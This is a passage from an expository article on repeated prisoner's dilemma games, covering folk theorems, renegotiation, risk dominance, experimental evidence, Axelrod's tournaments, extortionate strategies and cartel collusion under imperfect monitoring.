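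| Finite version (1985) | Long game with a known end; a better and a worse stage-game equilibrium for each player; the same dimension condition | Approximately all feasible payoffs above the minmax level |

### An equilibrium that exploits one player

The point (3, 3) has no special status in any of these theorems. Suppose Row and Column both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. While they follow it, Row gets 3, 5, 3, 5 and so on, and Column gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. As δ approaches 1, their average payoffs approach 4 and 1.5.

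If Column defects in an even round, when Row exploits them, Column gains only 1 in that round and loses the 3 due in the next. From that point, following the pattern is worth 3δ/(1 − δ²) to Column and defecting is worth 1/(1 − δ), so Column follows the pattern if δ is at least 1/2.

The temptation is much stronger in the odd rounds. Column can then get 5 instead of 3, and what Column gives up begins with a round of being exploited. Staying on the path is at least as good as defecting when

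3/(1 − δ²) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² and collecting terms gives 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84. Staying is worth 15.8 and defecting 14 when δ = 0.9, compared with 8.3 and 9 when δ = 0.8. Row, who benefits from the arrangement, needs a discount factor of only about 0.37 to stick to it. No other threat could lower this pattern's threshold below 0.84, because permanent defection already holds Column to the minmax payoff.

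Column would much prefer that both players cooperate in every round, which would give Column an average of 3. But if Column expects Row to respond to any protest with permanent defection, protesting would leave Column with 1 per round instead of about 1.5. The same reasoning with the names swapped supports an equilibrium in which Column exploits Row. The folk theorem leaves open how players settle on a division, which is a question about bargaining.

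Players who are too impatient to sustain mutual cooperation can sometimes sustain an unequal pattern, such as taking turns exploiting each other. Whenever δ is above 1/4, both players prefer taking turns to permanent defection, even the one who cooperates first. At δ = 0.4, for example, Row and Column can sustain taking turns but not mutual cooperation. The player who defects first averages about 3.6 and the other about 1.4.

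### Why repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation

The folk theorem proves that cooperation is possible in repeated games if players are patient enough. People often take it to mean that repeated interaction leads to cooperation, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, each player has to consider the risk that the other won't follow it. Blonski and Spagnolo found in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that this risk often makes cooperation implausible even at discount factors high enough to make it an equilibrium.

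Real players may also not be patient enough, since the theorem proves only that some threshold for δ exists below 1. Suppose that a round lasts a year, that each player's patience is 0.95, and that the relationship has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, so that δ is about 0.90. This is well above the threshold with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But if the payoff for mutual defection were 2.8 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 2/2.2, or about 0.91, and no strategy could sustain steady cooperation.

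Players can be less patient and still reach the threshold if they can respond to a defection sooner. An annual discount factor of 0.90 corresponds to a monthly one of about 0.99, so the same two players could cooperate if they observed each other and chose their actions every month.

A more basic complaint is that the theory allows nearly every outcome and so predicts nothing. Ray describes the folk theorem as a dilemma for economists, who turned to repeated games to explain collusion and ended up "explaining too much". Any hundred rounds of play could be the start of an equilibrium, because they barely affect the average payoffs of a sufficiently patient player. Seeing people cooperate is therefore weak evidence that the theory explains why they do.

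One reply is that the theory predicts much more when the discount factor is known. At 0.8, for example, it rules out the pattern in which Row exploits Column every second round, and below 0.5 it rules out steady cooperation. Dal Bó's experiment supported predictions of this kind. That answers part of the complaint, but the theory still doesn't predict which of the possible outcomes will occur.

Another reply is to accept that limit. The folk theorem identifies the arrangements that players could keep without outside enforcement, and something else, such as custom or communication, has to explain which one they adopt. Ray takes this view when he writes that choosing among equilibria requires considerations beyond the definition of equilibrium. If so, repetition alone does not explain cooperation.

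Some economists hoped to narrow the range of equilibrium outcomes by assuming that each player might, with a small probability, be irrational in some specific way. Such models often have far fewer equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the result depends on the kind of irrationality assumed. In a long two-player game with a known end, a modeller can support almost any feasible payoffs above the minmax level by choosing a suitable kind of irrationality, however small its probability. The modeller therefore still has to choose among outcomes, by judging which kinds of irrationality are plausible.

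### When players can talk their way out of a punishment

Grim trigger has another weakness, which appears only if the players can talk. After Row defects, the strategy requires both of them to defect forever, for 1 each. Column could propose that they go back to cooperating, for 3 each, and Row would agree. But if Row expects this conversation, the threat no longer deters Row, who can take 5 now, apologise, and return to 3.

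Subgame perfection doesn't exclude this problem, because it only requires that no player could gain by departing from the punishment alone. Game theorists call a joint decision to abandon it renegotiation. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives a two-round example in which the chance to renegotiate leaves both players worse off. The stage game has one equilibrium that pays each player 3 and another that pays each 1. It also has a cooperative outcome that pays each player 4, but a player who deviates from it gets 5. If δ is at least 1/2, the players can cooperate in the first round by agreeing to play the equilibrium worth 3 in the second if both comply and the one worth 1 if anyone cheats. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the equilibrium worth 3 whatever happened in the first. Nothing then deters cheating in the first round, so the best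 they can do is get 3 twice instead of 4 and then 3.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed a test for whether an agreement would survive renegotiation. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to continue in one way when another continuation in the same equilibrium would make them both better off. Past behaviour can still affect what happens next, so threats remain possible. But it can only move the players between continuations that they rank differently, so at least one of them always has a reason to refuse to switch.

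Permanent defection after a breach fails this test. The offender could instead do penance. If Row defects, Row has to cooperate in the next round while Column defects, and then both go back to cooperating. Column gets 5 during the penance, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving Row at once, so it has no reason to skip the penance.

If Row defects from cooperation, it gains 2 but loses 3 in the next round, so defecting brings no net gain if δ is at least 2/3. If Row then refuses the penance, it gets 1 instead of 0 but faces the penance again in the following round, so refusing brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/3. A discount factor of 2/3 is therefore enough to deter both, and it is also the threshold at which mutual tit-for-tat becomes a Nash equilibrium. But unlike tit-for-tat players, players who keep track of who owes penance can resume cooperating after one round of it.

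A longer penance works for less patient players. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.58. If a public coin toss after each round of penance decides whether Row must do another, the threshold falls to 0.5, the same as for grim trigger.

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, van Damme (1986) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible, individually rational outcome with punishments that always benefit the punisher. This corrected Farrell, who had claimed in notes circulated in 1983 and 1984 that cooperation could not survive. Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledged the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* and reported that cooperation is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. Exploitation can also survive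 renegotiation. In the equilibrium that gives Row about 4 and Column about 1.5, if Column deviates, Row can punish it by defecting while Column cooperates, which gives Row 5.

### Where renegotiation does limit agreements

The prisoner's dilemma is a favorable case because the action that hurts the offender also benefits the victim. For a punishment of player 1 to survive renegotiation, Farrell and Maskin require a pair of actions that gives player 2 at least as much as the original agreement and gives player 1 less than the agreement even if player 1 replies as well as possible to player 2's action. In many games, some agreements have no such pair.

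One of their examples is a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and divide a maximum joint profit of 1. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division that gives both a positive profit. If they can renegotiate, each firm must get more than 1/9. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose, so to punish it, its rival must produce so much that the price falls and the rival's own profit drops below its agreed share. Both would then prefer to call off the punishment. If the firms compete by setting prices instead, each must get at least about 0.318.

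Some efficient agreement is usually possible even when players can renegotiate. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that if the players are patient enough, almost every two-player game has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The exceptions include a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the only weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs are those of the single-round equilibrium. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof that their conditions are sufficient, and gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions.

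In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes work with Bruno Strulovici that uses renegotiation to address the criticism that repeated games predict too little. They assume that players always agree on efficient cooperation when they meet to renegotiate, and that they meet as often as possible without making punishments too short to deter cheating. In some two-player games, these assumptions leave essentially one outcome, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what they could gain by cheating.

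That prediction has odd consequences. A cartel member that cuts its production costs gets a larger share, because it now has more to gain from undercutting the others. A partner in a joint project who finds a cheaper way to contribute gets less, because shirking now saves them less. Economists could test the prediction against data, but it depends heavily on the assumed rules of negotiation and doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish without waste.

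The weak test also allows permanent mutual defection. If Row and Column defect in every round whatever has happened, their equilibrium has only one continuation, so it contains no better one for them to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong test, which an equilibrium fails if another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium offers both players more. Permanent defection fails the strong test when the players are patient enough to cooperate, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

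## Which of the possible outcomes players actually reach

When steady cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria, whether Row and Column reach one or the other depends on what each player expects the other to do.

### The risk of cooperating alone

Suppose Row and Column each consider only two strategies, grim trigger and defecting in every round. At δ = 0.75, their total discounted payoffs are:

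| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays grim trigger | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| Row always defects | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If players choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt. When Column plays grim trigger, Row gets 4 more by doing the same than by always defecting. When Column always defects, Row gets 1 less with grim trigger, because Row cooperates alone in the first round. Let p be the probability that Column plays grim trigger. Row's two strategies have the same expected payoff when 4p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.2, so Row should play grim trigger if p is above 0.2.

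For other payoffs and discount factors, the gain from meeting a cooperator is G = (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T and the loss from meeting a defector is L = P − S. The break-even probability is L/(L + G). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this simplifies to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which gives:

| Discount factor | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |

At 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger, a player does better to defect unless certain that the other will cooperate.

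In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule for choosing between two equilibria under this kind of doubt. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is risk dominant when the break-even probability is at most one half. This requires a discount factor of at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 in the running example. The threshold is the same for tit-for-tat as for grim trigger, because the two strategies behave identically against someone who always defects.

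The break-even probability depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone, but the condition for equilibrium doesn't, because in equilibrium nobody expects to receive S. If S fell from 0 to −15 in the running example, mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium at any discount factor above 0.5, but at a discount factor of 0.75 a player would have to be 80 per cent sure that the other would cooperate before trying it.

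### What happens in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how well equilibrium and risk dominance predict what people do once they have practised. Each of 266 New York University undergraduates played between 23 and 77 repeated games with random endings, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The six treatments combined an R of 32, 40 or 48 with a 1/2 or 3/4 chance of another round, and each student took part in only one. The last two columns of the table show the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game.

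| Chance of another round | R | Break-even probability | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none (not an equilibrium) | 34 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54 | 19 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57 | 39 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34 | 26 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37 | 61 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57 | 85 |

Beginners' choices were only weakly related to the break-even probability, but cooperation over all games was closely related to it. Where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, it fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to under 6 per cent after about 110 rounds of play. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. In the three treatments where it was both an equilibrium and risk dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent.

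In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, fewer students cooperated in the last game than in the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that being an equilibrium may be necessary for cooperation to arise among experienced players, but that neither this nor risk dominance is sufficient. Only the treatment with the highest reward and the longest games produced high cooperation in every session.

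Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, a broader base for a general claim than six treatments at one university. The data covered 32 treatments, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 per cent where it was. The figures were 16 per cent where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 per cent where it was. Papers co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both supplied 73 per cent of the participants, but they report that the main results also hold in the other papers. The version published in 2018 has the same conclusion, that cooperation is high only where it is very robust to doubts about the other player.

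Two treatments in the pooled data show how much the payoff for cooperating alone (S) matters. In both, the chance of another round was 7/8 and cooperation was risk dominant. On a scale where R is 3 and P is 1, the first treatment had T = 3.67 and S = 0.33, and the second had T = 4 and S = −6. The break-even probability was about 5 per cent in the first and about 35 per cent in the second. In the seventh game, 86 per cent of participants in the first treatment began by cooperating, compared with about a third in the second.

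The pooled data also explain why early experiments, in which participants played only one repeated game per treatment, found that repetition made little difference. In the later data, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 adds an estimated 13 percentage points to cooperation in a person's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth.

### The strategies people seem to use

Experimenters can see players' actions but not the strategies behind them. If two people cooperate for an entire game, each might be playing grim trigger, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, since those strategies differ only after someone defects. Researchers usually either choose a list of candidate strategies and estimate what mixture of them, allowing for occasional mistakes, best explains everyone's choices over many games, or ask participants to specify a complete strategy.

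Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey compares 17 treatments in which researchers used one of these methods. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority of strategies in 15 of them. The proportions changed with the incentives. In the 2011 experiment, an estimated 91 per cent of students always defected in the treatment least favourable to cooperation. None did in the most favourable, where 55 per cent played tit-for-tat. In all but one treatment, few people cooperated unconditionally. Many people used tit-for-tat, even though its threat to retaliate is usually not credible.

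The economist Yves Breitmoser disputes this. He argued in 2015 that most experienced players behave as if they randomise after the first round, with probabilities that depend only on what happened in the round before. The averages fit that description. In a larger collection of experiments, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 5 per cent after mutual defection, and about a third of the time after a round in which only one player had cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, after the fourth game, five fixed strategies account perfectly for 84 per cent of play in games lasting more than one round. But short games fit many strategies, and the figure is 79 per cent when only games of more than two rounds are counted. The one-third average doesn't settle the matter by itself, because it could also come from a mixture of people who always forgive and people who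 never do.

### Predicting cooperation from experience and beliefs

Since the survey, the most direct attempt to improve on risk dominance has been a model of learning. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, tried to forecast the cooperation rate in an experimental session without using any choices made in it. Across their 161 sessions, with 2,612 participants, cooperation averaged 10.5 per cent where it wasn't an equilibrium, 18.6 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6 per cent where it was risk dominant.

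In their model, a person's chance of cooperating at the start of their first game depends on how far the discount factor exceeds the risk-dominance threshold. After each game, the person becomes more likely to repeat their opening action, by an amount that depends on how much they earned. Experience changes only this opening action. In later rounds of each game, everyone follows the same probabilities, which are close to those Breitmoser described.

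Two people who learn in the same way can therefore end up behaving very differently because of early luck. In one of their examples, the discount factor is 0.8, at the risk-dominance threshold, and a newcomer has a 43 per cent chance of opening with cooperation. If the first game consists of five rounds of mutual cooperation, the chance rises to 66 per cent. If the newcomer instead exploits a cooperator in the first round and both defect for the other four, it falls to 31 per cent.

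A simple regression on the gap between the discount factor and the risk-dominance threshold predicted cooperation rates with 63 per cent less squared error than guessing the same rate for every session. The learning model reduced the error by 73 per cent, and the best machine-learning method by 72 per cent. The learning model's advantage was larger when the researchers predicted treatments unlike those in the training data, with reductions of 80 and 73 per cent. This suggests that the model captures something about how people learn, although it still describes students in laboratories who can see each other's actions perfectly.

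Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also found that initial cooperation tends to rise with experience when the discount factor is more than 0.15 above the risk-dominance threshold, and to fall when it is below the threshold. In between, initial cooperation stays at around half. In the running example, this intermediate range is 0.6 to 0.75. Even after 10,000 simulated games, the model's 90 per cent range for cooperation in intermediate cases was 0 to 79 per cent. A few sessions with discount factors in the intermediate range would therefore be poor evidence about what players generally do.

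Differences in what players expect of each other help explain why cooperators and defectors can coexist for so long. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) had participants estimate, before learning each round's outcome, how likely the other player was to cooperate. These estimates were generally accurate but varied widely between people. Cooperators whose partner defected in the first round lowered their estimate by more than 40 percentage points on average. Most people's strategies were close to the best available given their own beliefs, so a pessimist who defected and an optimist who cooperated could both be acting sensibly.

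These differences are hard to correct through experience, because players seldom face the situations that would distinguish one common strategy from another. For example, a person who always opens with defection never learns how many partners would have kept cooperating. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked players directly about others' strategies and likewise found that beliefs strongly predict cooperation.

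### Larger groups, and players who can talk

In a larger group, a player needs more confidence in each of the others for cooperating to be worthwhile. In the experiment in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024), a player who cooperated received $20 if everyone else in the group cooperated and $2 otherwise. A defector received $29 or $11 in the same two cases. With a 3/4 chance of another round, cooperating has the same expected payoff as defecting when the probability that all the others will cooperate is 1/3. In a pair, this is the probability that the one other player cooperates. In a group of four whose members decide independently, each of the other three must cooperate with probability 0.69, because 0.69³ is about 1/3.

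First-round cooperation among experienced players was 50.3 per cent in pairs and 3.5 per cent in groups of four. The researchers also lowered the temptation to defect by enough to exactly offset the effect of the larger group in the break-even calculation. As predicted, cooperation in later rounds didn't change significantly. The calculation poorly predicted first-round choices in the larger groups, so it seems better at predicting whether a group will sustain cooperation than whether its members will attempt it.

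Even under a more lenient rule, where cooperation by any two of the four players was enough for success, players cooperated less than in ordinary pairs. The four had to work out which two would contribute and which two would free-ride.

In a treatment where less than 1 per cent of players had cooperated in the first round, 95 per cent did so once they could exchange free-form messages beforehand. The messages were not binding, but they removed much of the doubt. They had no effect when the researchers changed the discount factor so that cooperation was only just an equilibrium. Maximilian Andres of the University of Potsdam has proposed a separate critical discount factor for players who can communicate before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Laboratory tests used payoff changes for which this factor and the usual thresholds gave different predictions, and cooperation changed as the new factor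 predicted.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to study which strategies would do best, a different question from which strategies people use. Both tournaments used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For the first, game theorists submitted 14 programs. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) recounts that tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport, scored the most points overall and won.

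Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. This time he received 62, some from readers of personal computer magazines. Each round now had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, so a game had about an even chance of lasting more than 200 rounds, and nobody could plan to defect in a known final round. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

Many people concluded that a good strategy should never defect first, retaliate when the other player defects, forgive afterwards and be easy to understand. Tit-for-tat does all of this, but it can at best draw a match because it never defects more often than its opponent. It won the tournaments by reaching mutual cooperation with many opponents and losing little to the rest, so its success depends on which strategies it faces.

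A strategy's rank in a tournament depends on which other strategies enter, as an example with three programs shows. Suppose tit-for-tat, always defect and always cooperate each play 200 rounds against one another and against a copy of themselves. Tit-for-tat gets 600 points against its copy, 600 against the cooperator and 199 against the defector, for a total of 1,399. The defector gets only 200 against its copy and 204 against tit-for-tat, but it gets 1,000 against the cooperator and wins with 1,404. If grim trigger replaces the cooperator, tit-for-tat still gets 1,399 and ties with grim trigger for first place, while the defector drops to 608 because it no longer has an unconditional cooperator to exploit.

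In the real tournaments, a strategy's success also depended on the other entries. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the second tournament's entries would have scored substantially better than tit-for-tat in the first. Their designers had studied the first tournament's programs, but in the second tournament the new entries played one another.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) gives the most thorough re-analysis. The researchers restored the surviving Fortran programs and ran them with modern software, because Axelrod's code for the tournament itself is lost. Tit-for-tat won again, and successful programs again tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. But the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which was hard to displace as long as the original entries made up the majority. The victory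 is therefore reproducible with those 62 entries, but it is much weaker evidence that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in other populations.

### How to extort cooperation

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can unilaterally secure a larger share of the gains from an opponent who is free to respond in any way. For three decades after the tournaments, researchers had mostly assumed this was impossible. Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies fix the ratio between the two players' surpluses, the amounts by which their average payoffs exceed the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

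One such strategy guarantees Row three times Column's surplus. Row starts with either action and then cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round:

| Previous round | Probability that Row cooperates | Change from Row's last action | Row's surplus minus three times Column's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Row cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
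| Only Column cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for instance, Row's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −2/13, or −4/26. Over a very long game these changes must average zero, because Row's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the fourth column is 26 times the number beside it, so the fourth column must also average zero. Row's average surplus is therefore exactly three times Column's. The argument doesn't depend on Column's behaviour, so Column can't change the ratio with a cleverer strategy or a longer memory.

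Column can still choose the size of the surplus. If Column always defects, both players end up with 1. If Column always cooperates, Row cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives Row an average of 3.73 and Column 1.91. Column can't get more than 1.91, so a Column player who adjusts towards higher payoffs will learn to cooperate fully, and Row will get almost twice as much as Column.

Column might instead refuse and lose 0.91 per round, hoping that Row, who then loses 2.73, will change strategy. Extortion therefore depends on Column believing that Row won't change. It also gains nothing against tit-for-tat, which always ends up with about the same average as its opponent, because two surpluses can be equal while one is three times the other only if both are zero. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1, and in a population where extortion is common, it earns no more than constant defection.

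### Partners and rivals

Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, used results of this kind to distinguish two aims a player can have in a repeated game. Partners aim for mutual cooperation, so they cooperate with each other and respond to defection firmly enough that no opponent can average more than R. Rivals refuse to score below any opponent, even if both scores are low.

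Always defecting and extortion are both rival strategies. Neither is a partner strategy, because two players who use them get 1 each instead of 3. A more generous version of tit-for-tat, which lets one defection in five pass, is a partner strategy but not a rival one. Someone who always defects against it averages 1.8 and leaves the generous player with 0.8, and a rival strategy never lets the opponent come out ahead. It is still a partner strategy because the defector would have averaged 3 by cooperating, and so has no reason to keep defecting. This kind of forgiveness is useful when players make mistakes.

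In a long game without mistakes, a player can sustain cooperation with a willing partner and still avoid falling far behind a defector. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate with copies of themselves, and a defector can get at most 5 points ahead of them, which is negligible when averaged over many rounds. The two aims conflict when a player must risk falling behind to start or restore cooperation.

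### When relative position matters

Axelrod ranked programs by total points. If he had ranked them by matches won, tit-for-tat would have come last or tied for last, and a program that always defected would never have lost a match. Ranking by wins would have made the players' interests purely opposed, even with the same programs and payoffs, because two programs can't both win a match.

Most real rivals care about both their own results and their position relative to the other player. Suppose each player values an outcome at their own payoff minus a fraction w of the other's. With w = 1/4, the value of mutual cooperation falls from 3 to 2.25, mutual defection from 1 to 0.75, and cooperating alone from 0 to −1.25. Defecting alone is still worth 5, because the other player gets nothing. The table applies the two thresholds to these adjusted payoffs.

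| Weight on the other's payoff (w) | δ needed for a cooperative equilibrium | δ needed for risk dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1/4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 3/4 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.75, a weight of 1/4 raises the break-even probability from 0.20 to 0.53. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer risk dominant, and in the experiments people mostly learn to defect when this is the case. At w = 1, only the difference between the payoffs counts, so the game is zero-sum. No amount of patience can then support cooperation, because the players have nothing to gain together.

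The pooled prisoner's dilemma data contain little evidence on this question, because most of those experiments paid people according to their own points. An exception among the earlier studies is Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan's 1978 experiment, which gave a prize to the best player. When the chance of another round was about 0.9, 36 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round, compared with the 62 per cent that Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey predicts for beginners with the same payoffs. The prize may have contributed to the gap, but the participants were also playing against programmed opponents. They were competing with one another for the prize, so outscoring the program did not in itself help them win it.

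## Cooperation when actions are hard to observe

So far, Row and Column have seen each other's moves as soon as each round ends, but real rivals often lack this information. A firm can give a customer a secret discount, and a fishing fleet can land part of its catch at night. Game theorists use the term "monitoring" for what players learn about each other's past actions, and how accurately and how soon they learn it.

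Information can be accurate but late, as when a December audit reveals that boats overfished in January. It can also be prompt but noisy, so a bad result might be due to defection or bad luck. Noisy monitoring is public if all players see the same signal, such as a market price. It is private if each player sees something the others don't, such as a firm's own lost sales.

### Defections that come to light late

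Suppose Column plays grim trigger but learns of a defection only after k rounds. The delay must also hide Column's own losses, since a player who got 0 instead of 3 would know at once what had happened. Once Row has defected, Column is certain to find out, so Row may as well keep defecting until then. Row gets T for k rounds and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

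Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δᵏ gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When k is 1, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so Column must find out before the delay cuts the weight of future payoffs by more than half.

| Rounds until discovery (k) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
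| 12 | 0.94 |

Delay also makes it riskier to cooperate with a stranger. At δ = 0.9 and with immediate discovery, a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should choose grim trigger if the other player is more than 6 per cent likely to do the same. With a four-round delay, the threshold rises to 36 per cent, because when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator now loses and the defector gains for four rounds instead of one.

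### Price wars that nobody caused

Noise creates a different problem, because players may punish someone who has done nothing wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed this problem in a cartel whose members restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not the other firms' output or the level of demand. If the price drops, a member may have overproduced, or demand may have fallen.

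The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each produces its restricted share. If the price falls below it, they all switch for a fixed time to the output they would choose in a single-round equilibrium, like the medium output in Abreu's market. Then they go back to restricting output.

A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from slightly raising output exactly equals the added probability of a price war times the profit the firm would lose in one, so no firm gains by overproducing, and none does. Price wars still occur, because demand sometimes falls even when no firm has overproduced.

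The firms fight a price war even though each can work out that the others kept to the agreement. During the war, each firm's output is its best reply to the others' output, so no firm gains by cutting its output alone. If the firms ignored low prices on the grounds that nobody cheats, low prices would have no consequences and everybody would cheat. As with grim trigger, the threat is less credible if the firms can meet and agree to call it off.

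The running example can show the cost. Suppose Row and Column see only a shared signal after each round, either good or bad, and that 5, 3, 1 and 0 are average payoffs. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.6 if one of them defects. After a bad signal both defect for N rounds and then start afresh. If q is the probability of a false alarm, here 0.1, Green and Porter's formula gives the total value of cooperating as

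V = P/(1 − δ) + (R − P)/(1 − δ + q(δ − δᴺ⁺¹)).

The first term is the value of permanent defection. The second is the extra value of cooperation, which shrinks as false alarms become more common or punishments longer. A single defection gains 2 and has an expected cost of

δ × (0.6 − 0.1) × (1 − δᴺ) × (V − P/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.9, this gives:

| Rounds of punishment | Expected cost of defecting once | Average payoff from cooperating |
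|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.96 | (does not deter) |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 2.26 |
| Forever | 4.74 | 2.05 |

Four rounds is the shortest punishment that works. The players then average 2.53 instead of 3, even though neither ever chooses to defect when they are supposed to cooperate. They have to carry out the punishment regularly, so it should be no harsher than necessary. If they could see each other's every action, a harsher threat would not lower their payoffs, because they would never have to carry it out.

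Better monitoring reduces this loss. If false alarms fell to 2 per cent and a defection still added 50 percentage points to the chance of a bad signal, three rounds of punishment would be enough to deter it, and the average would rise to 2.91. Worse monitoring can make cooperation impossible. If a defection raised the chance of a bad signal only from 10 to 30 per cent, even permanent punishment wouldn't deter it.

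A cartel can also reduce the cost of price wars by setting its price below the full monopoly price. The firms earn less in normal times, but the price wars are fewer or shorter. Green and Porter note that the best agreement of this kind generally makes this trade.

Economists had usually taken repeated price wars as a sign that collusion was failing, and some concluded that governments didn't need to intervene in such markets. If the model is right, a market with regular price wars may contain a cartel that is working well.

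### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought American rail freight fitted their assumptions well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of three to five railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated legally, before the Sherman Act of 1890, and set official rates and market shares for its members.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain weekly railway prices and quantities from 1880 to 1886. He rejected that hypothesis in favour of one in which the railways switched between collusion and competition. His method treats the switches as unobserved, and estimates which weeks were collusive and which were competitive from the part of the price that demand, season, costs and the entry of new lines don't explain.

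The trade press also reported whether members were keeping to the agreement. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) compares the two measures. The table shows how many weeks the cartel was stable.

| Year | Weeks in the data | Stable according to the press | Stable according to Porter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
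| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

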